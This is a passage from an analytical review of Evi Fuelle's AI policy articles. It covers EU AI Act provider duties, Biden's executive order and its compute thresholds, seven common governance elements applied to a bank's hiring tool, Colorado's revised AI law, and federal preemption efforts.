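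The final Act keeps the basic division but handles these cases better. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) describes the result as a chain of model providers, system providers and deployers. Under Article 25, the hospital would become the provider if it put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modified it, or changed the purpose of another system so that it became high-risk. Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system must agree in writing how they will share information and give help. Suppliers of open-source parts are exempt unless the part is a general-purpose model. The 2026 amendments made breaches of these cooperation duties subject to fines.

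This partly meets Fuelle's aim of giving everyone in the chain a reason to ask for proof that a system is fair. The Act requires suppliers to share information, but information about a dataset doesn't prove that the dataset is fair. Andrade and Zarra had suggested going further, with a category of "co-providers" for companies that build a system together, but lawmakers didn't adopt it.

### Foreseeable risks and misleading explanations

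The draft required providers of high-risk systems to identify "known and foreseeable risks". Fuelle argued this was too vague because people's knowledge of AI varies so much. Credo AI had asked during the trial, "'Known and foreseeable' to whom? To a regulator? To a PhD-level data scientist?"

Most of the 45 participants who answered this question said they understood the phrase, so Credo AI was in the minority. But their examples suggest that Credo AI had a point. They mostly listed technical causes, such as biased data or a model whose accuracy declines over time, and said much less about how these might affect people. For example, a bank that writes down "biased data" has identified a fault, but not the resulting risk that it turns down women who would have repaid their loans.

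The final Act refers to "reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Naming these kinds of harm answers part of the objection, but the Act still doesn't say how much expertise the person looking for them should have. One participant, the Irish governance firm Enzai, was content to rely on English law's test of what a reasonable person would foresee. That view has some merit, since Andrade and Zarra found that the draft's very detailed documentation rules mostly led companies to ask for still more guidance. Fuelle was right that companies would need more than the phrase itself, but the EU left much of the detail to technical standards, whose late arrival helped to delay the high-risk duties.

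Fuelle also warned about explanations. Many AI models are too complex for anyone to see how they reach their results, so developers add tools that give a simpler account. She said such an account can give people false confidence in a model even when it is wrong. For example, a credit model might turn down a loan because of the applicant's postcode, while the tool gives "short credit history" as the reason. The loan officer finds this sensible and approves the refusal, but might have looked at the file more carefully if there had been no explanation.

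Fuelle wrote that "research has shown" this effect but cited none. The main Open Loop report contains no evidence for it either. Some participants had a different worry, that users would ignore or misread explanations, and nobody measured how an explanation affected a user's judgement. Both the draft and the final text of the Act address a related risk, "automation bias", which is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of it. Neither text defines a good explanation. Fuelle concluded that the question needed more research, which was reasonable.

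### Targeted checks and sandboxes

For the law as a whole, Fuelle recommended "specific and targeted compliance checks" that take account of how a company uses a system, rather than a single set of checks for everyone. More specific checks each fit fewer systems, so this approach requires many of them. She didn't say in the article who should write them or give an example of a good one. The Act is a rough compromise between uniform and specific checks. It sets the same broad requirements for all high-risk systems, lets providers take the intended purpose into account, and leaves the specifics to standards.

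Credo AI's most practical suggestion in the trial was about regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision before selling it. It wanted participants to be able to raise problems without fear that regulators would later use them against the company. The final Act gives much of this protection. Authorities can't fine a company for breaking the Act in a sandbox if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, although it remains liable for any damage it causes. Each member state now has until 2 August 2027 to set up at least one sandbox, according to Cuatrecasas.

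## Articles on US policy and on what companies should do

US AI policy has changed even more abruptly than the EU's since Fuelle began writing about it. In November 2023 she explained a presidential order that lasted less than fifteen months, and in January 2025 she advised companies on what to do when the rules keep changing.

### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI on 30 October 2023. Presidents can issue such orders to federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel them. Credo AI had staff at the signing. In *Understanding the White House Executive Order*, Fuelle and Singh (2023) compared the 111-page text to "a king-size candy bar" for people who work on AI.

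Most of the order gave tasks to agencies. Its main new duties for companies applied to developers of the most powerful models. They had to report to the government on their training plans, the results of red-teaming (in which testers attack a model to bring out dangerous behaviour) and how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Companies that acquired very large computing clusters had to report those too.

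The order used training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, to decide which models were powerful enough. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations in general and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A common rule of thumb for language models gives a sense of the scale:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly above the general threshold, so its developer would have had to report it. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen. The general threshold was ten times the one the EU later adopted for "systemic risk".

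### Compute as a measure of danger

Fuelle and Singh called the combination of compute and intended use "a reasonable first step", because it directed scrutiny at the systems with the greatest risk. Compute also has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

They doubted that the computing threshold would work for long as a proxy for dangerous capabilities. They didn't explain why, but there are good reasons. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so more and more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. A small model can also learn much of a large one's skill by training on its answers. The officials who drafted the order seem to have expected some of this, since they made the thresholds provisional and told the Commerce Department to update them.

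They also objected that biology was the only field with its own threshold, which they thought too narrow to catch every system with "the potential for extreme societal impact". They didn't name another field to add. Hacking is an obvious candidate, but a lower threshold for models trained on computer code would have caught nearly every large language model.

They proposed adding "more direct pre-deployment evaluations of capabilities", along with evidence of how systems affect people in real use. For hacking, that would mean testing before release whether a model can help a novice break into a network, instead of guessing from its size. Evidence from real use matters for more ordinary software, such as a bank's hiring tool, which may be far below both thresholds and still wrongly reject thousands of people.

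This was a sound argument, but direct evaluation needs tests reliable enough for a clean result to be informative, and few such tests existed in 2023. Compute still seems useful for deciding which developers must run the tests. The EU adopted roughly this combination of compute and direct evaluation.

Fuelle and Singh also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to suit themselves. If only the makers of large models helped agencies write the testing standards, they could choose tests that their own models would pass. Fuelle and Singh therefore wanted agencies to involve people who research audits, benchmarks and evaluations. The warning was reasonable, but Credo AI was one of the organisations that would have gained a role in writing the standards.

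They expected the order to "inevitably force change" across private industry. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to draw up an AI Action Plan (Brookings, *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan*, 2025). He did so in Executive Order 14179, titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", according to CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank. Neither that order nor the July 2025 plan restored the reporting duties.

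Direct evaluation came back in a weaker form. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website, Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for the government to test frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who runs the Atlantic Council's technology programmes, wrote in the council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* that the order's success would depend on how collaboratively officials put it into practice. Fuelle and Singh had made much the same point about Biden's order.

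### Seven common elements

In *Charting the Course for AI Policy*, published four days before Trump revoked the order, Fuelle (2025) called the previous year's mix of laws, standards and voluntary codes "a policy soup". They included the EU AI Act, a Canadian code of conduct for generative AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. A company that dealt with each one separately would repeat much of the work.

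Fuelle advised companies to start from the "common ground" instead, and listed seven elements that Credo AI's staff kept seeing at the state, federal and global levels. The November 2023 article had listed close equivalents of all seven among the duties of federal agencies. Most of them came from draft guidance on AI that affects people's rights or safety, written by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run.

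| Element in the 2025 article | Federal duty described in the 2023 article |
|---|---|
| Inventory of AI uses | Keep an inventory of AI use cases |
| System tests | Test the AI's performance in a real-world context before use |
| Human oversight | Set thresholds for periodic human review, train staff, and have people consider high-risk decisions |
| Independent evaluation | Have the agency's chief AI officer, an oversight board or another suitable office evaluate the AI |
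| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, expected benefit, risks and quality of the data |
| Public notice | Notify the public and publish plain-language documents |
| Continuing risk management | Monitor the AI in use and reduce new risks |

Many AI frameworks contain similar items, so the match doesn't show that Fuelle took one list from the other. It does suggest that the list was less tied to one law or president than the rest of the "soup". When Trump's OMB replaced the final version of the guidance in April 2025, it kept impact assessments, testing before use, monitoring and human oversight for AI it called "high-impact".

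Fuelle incorrectly wrote in the article that the EU AI Act and Colorado's law had "become enforceable". Both had been enacted, but the EU act's first bans would not take effect for more than two weeks, and Colorado's law never took effect.

### The seven elements applied to a hiring tool

Fuelle named the elements without explaining how to carry them out. As an illustration, suppose a bank wants to use software that ranks job applicants. In the article's order, it might do the following:

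1. **Inventory:** The bank records the tool, its vendor, its version and the manager responsible. While asking around, it discovers that one branch already uses a free trial of something similar, and records that too.
2. **System tests:** It runs the tool on 400 old applications that experienced recruiters have already judged, and compares the results. It calculates the impact ratio for women and checks whether people with career gaps drop down the ranking.
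3. **Human oversight:** A recruiter reads the applications and can overrule the tool. The bank counts how often this happens. If recruiters accept 498 of 500 recommendations, they may have stopped reading.
4. **Independent evaluation:** The bank's internal auditors or an outside firm repeat the tests. The vendor and the personnel department both want the tool to pass, so neither should do this.
5. **Impact assessment:** The bank writes down why it wants the tool, what it expects to gain, what data the vendor trained it on and whom it could harm.
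6. **Public notice:** The job advertisement tells applicants that software will rank them, what it considers and how to ask for a person to look again.
7. **Continuing risk management:** The bank repeats the tests every three months and after each update, having decided beforehand which results would make it switch the tool off.

In practice the bank should begin the impact assessment before the tests, because it can't decide what to test until it knows who might be harmed.

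The list doesn't specify how closely the tool must agree with the recruiters, or how much unfairness is acceptable. Fuelle acknowledged that AI governance would need "judgment calls", that regulators' views of acceptable privacy and accuracy would differ with their culture's attitude to risk, and that companies shouldn't expect "100% regulatory alignment".

### How much the rules overlap

Fuelle didn't estimate how much of each law the seven elements would cover. The nearest evidence is *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study of how the EU AI Act fits with older rules. It drew on 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025, and on a workshop with 15 participants. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it.

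The interviews supported Fuelle's idea. N26, a German online bank, saw "more or less 90% overlap" between the AI Act's formal assessment before sale and MaRisk, the German regulator's rules on how banks manage risk. Tiplu, a medical software company, said that much of what the Act requires on data quality and bias was already implicit in the EU's medical device rules. The software company SAP expected to report the same incident under the AI Act, the Data Act and cybersecurity law.

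However, the 90% is one bank's rough estimate for one procedure, not an estimate for AI laws in general. N26 also compared an AI law with banking rules, while most of Fuelle's examples were AI laws and frameworks from different countries.

When laws overlap, a company may still have to do the same work twice. An industrial engineering company complained of double documentation "with different approaches but similar content". Lawmakers can prevent some of this duplication by accepting one set of work for two laws. Under the AI Act, for example, a bank that follows EU financial rules on internal governance already meets most of the Act's quality management duty automatically.

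Sometimes the rules conflict. BMW told Hacker and colleagues that the Act and the GDPR define "biometric data" differently, so the same data could fall under one definition and not the other. An association of small digital firms pointed out that a company may need data on ethnicity, for example, to test for bias, but the GDPR restricts its use. The Act allows an exception under strict conditions, but the association found it unclear how to satisfy both laws. More tests and records won't resolve conflicts like these, because someone has to interpret the law.

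The seven elements therefore seem to be a good description of the work that many rules share but a poor guide to whether a company complies with any particular rule, because some duties are too specific for such a list. For example, Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that since October 2026 Connecticut has required employers to disclose in official layoff notices whether AI played a part.

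### Colorado's law and the federal challenge to the states

Fuelle praised US states for taking an "iterative approach" to AI policy and trying to write rules that companies could carry out. Colorado has since replaced its original AI Act, which never applied. The state passed the act in 2024 to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026 xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, challenged it in court. On 14 May the state repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

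The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is narrower than the old one (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift of focus from the technology itself to its real-world results. A bank will have to tell customers when it uses AI in decisions that affect them. If it refuses a loan, it must show the customer all the data the AI used and offer a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Fuelle's "public notice" covers the first duty, but nothing on her list clearly covers the other two, which give rights to an individual after a decision. All seven elements on her list concern what a company does about a system as a whole.

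It is uncertain how strictly Colorado will enforce the law at first. Mills reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of the xAI case. The attorney general was still working on detailed rules that month, and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, replied that this promise is not binding. In comments by Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, it asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or else a grace period or staged dates. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, but Zweifel-Keegan says they have "vastly different thresholds" for which businesses they cover.

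Federal politicians have tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every such move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Congress could override state laws by passing its own. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). After the November elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of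 state laws to survive but thought a federal standard was possible.

These changes in the law are the best argument for Fuelle's advice. A company that spent 2025 preparing for the exact wording of Colorado's first law will have wasted some of that effort, and much more than a company that worked through the seven elements. The list, unlike Fuelle's April 2023 advice on the EU AI Act, consists mostly of work that stays useful when laws change.

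### Trust and market access

The article's other main claim was that "trust enables market access". Fuelle argued that companies could build trust through voluntary commitments and early compliance, and that this would help them sell in the EU and elsewhere. She presented the claim as a lesson from discussions at Credo AI's own 2024 summit, where officials from the EU's AI Office had spoken on the subject. She offered little evidence for it, naming no company that had won a customer this way and giving no sales figures.

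The claim also doesn't distinguish legal access to a market from access gained through trust. A vendor will need to meet the EU AI Act's requirements before it can lawfully sell a new high-risk system in the EU, whether or not anyone trusts the vendor. Fuelle's example of a voluntary commitment was the European Commission's AI Pact, in which companies pledge to apply parts of the Act early. Signing it may impress a customer, but it doesn't replace any legal requirement.

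It is hard to test whether trust wins customers. Large, well-run companies are more likely both to sign pledges and to sell a lot, so a simple comparison would prove little. "Compliance as Competitive Advantage" came up in interviews by Hacker and colleagues, who grouped it under unequal conditions, next to the disproportionate burden on small firms. This suggests that any advantage may go mostly to companies that can afford a compliance department.

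### Writing since Credo AI

Fuelle appears to have published one bylined article since leaving Credo AI, and none on Scale AI's website. The article, Fuelle and Pan (2026), *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?*, appeared in the Atlantic Council's *GeoTech Cues* series on 21 September 2026. According to the series' summary, frontier AI is "exposing the limits of today's testing systems" and the United States needs "a national AI assurance ecosystem". Assurance here means the tests, audits and certificates that give outsiders grounds to rely on an AI system.

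Fuelle had already proposed the main idea in 2023, when she and Singh called for direct testing of models and "a robust AI assurance ecosystem" in government procurement, finance, insurance and hiring. The emphasis has since moved from companies that use AI to the most advanced models, and from individual industries to the whole country. The tone is also more alarmed, at least in the headline, which an editor may have written.

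Her employer, Scale AI, also has a commercial interest in this subject. It tests models, and in February 2025 it announced that the US AI Safety Institute had approved it as an outside evaluator. A national system of assurance would probably bring such companies more work, much as new AI laws brought customers to Credo AI.
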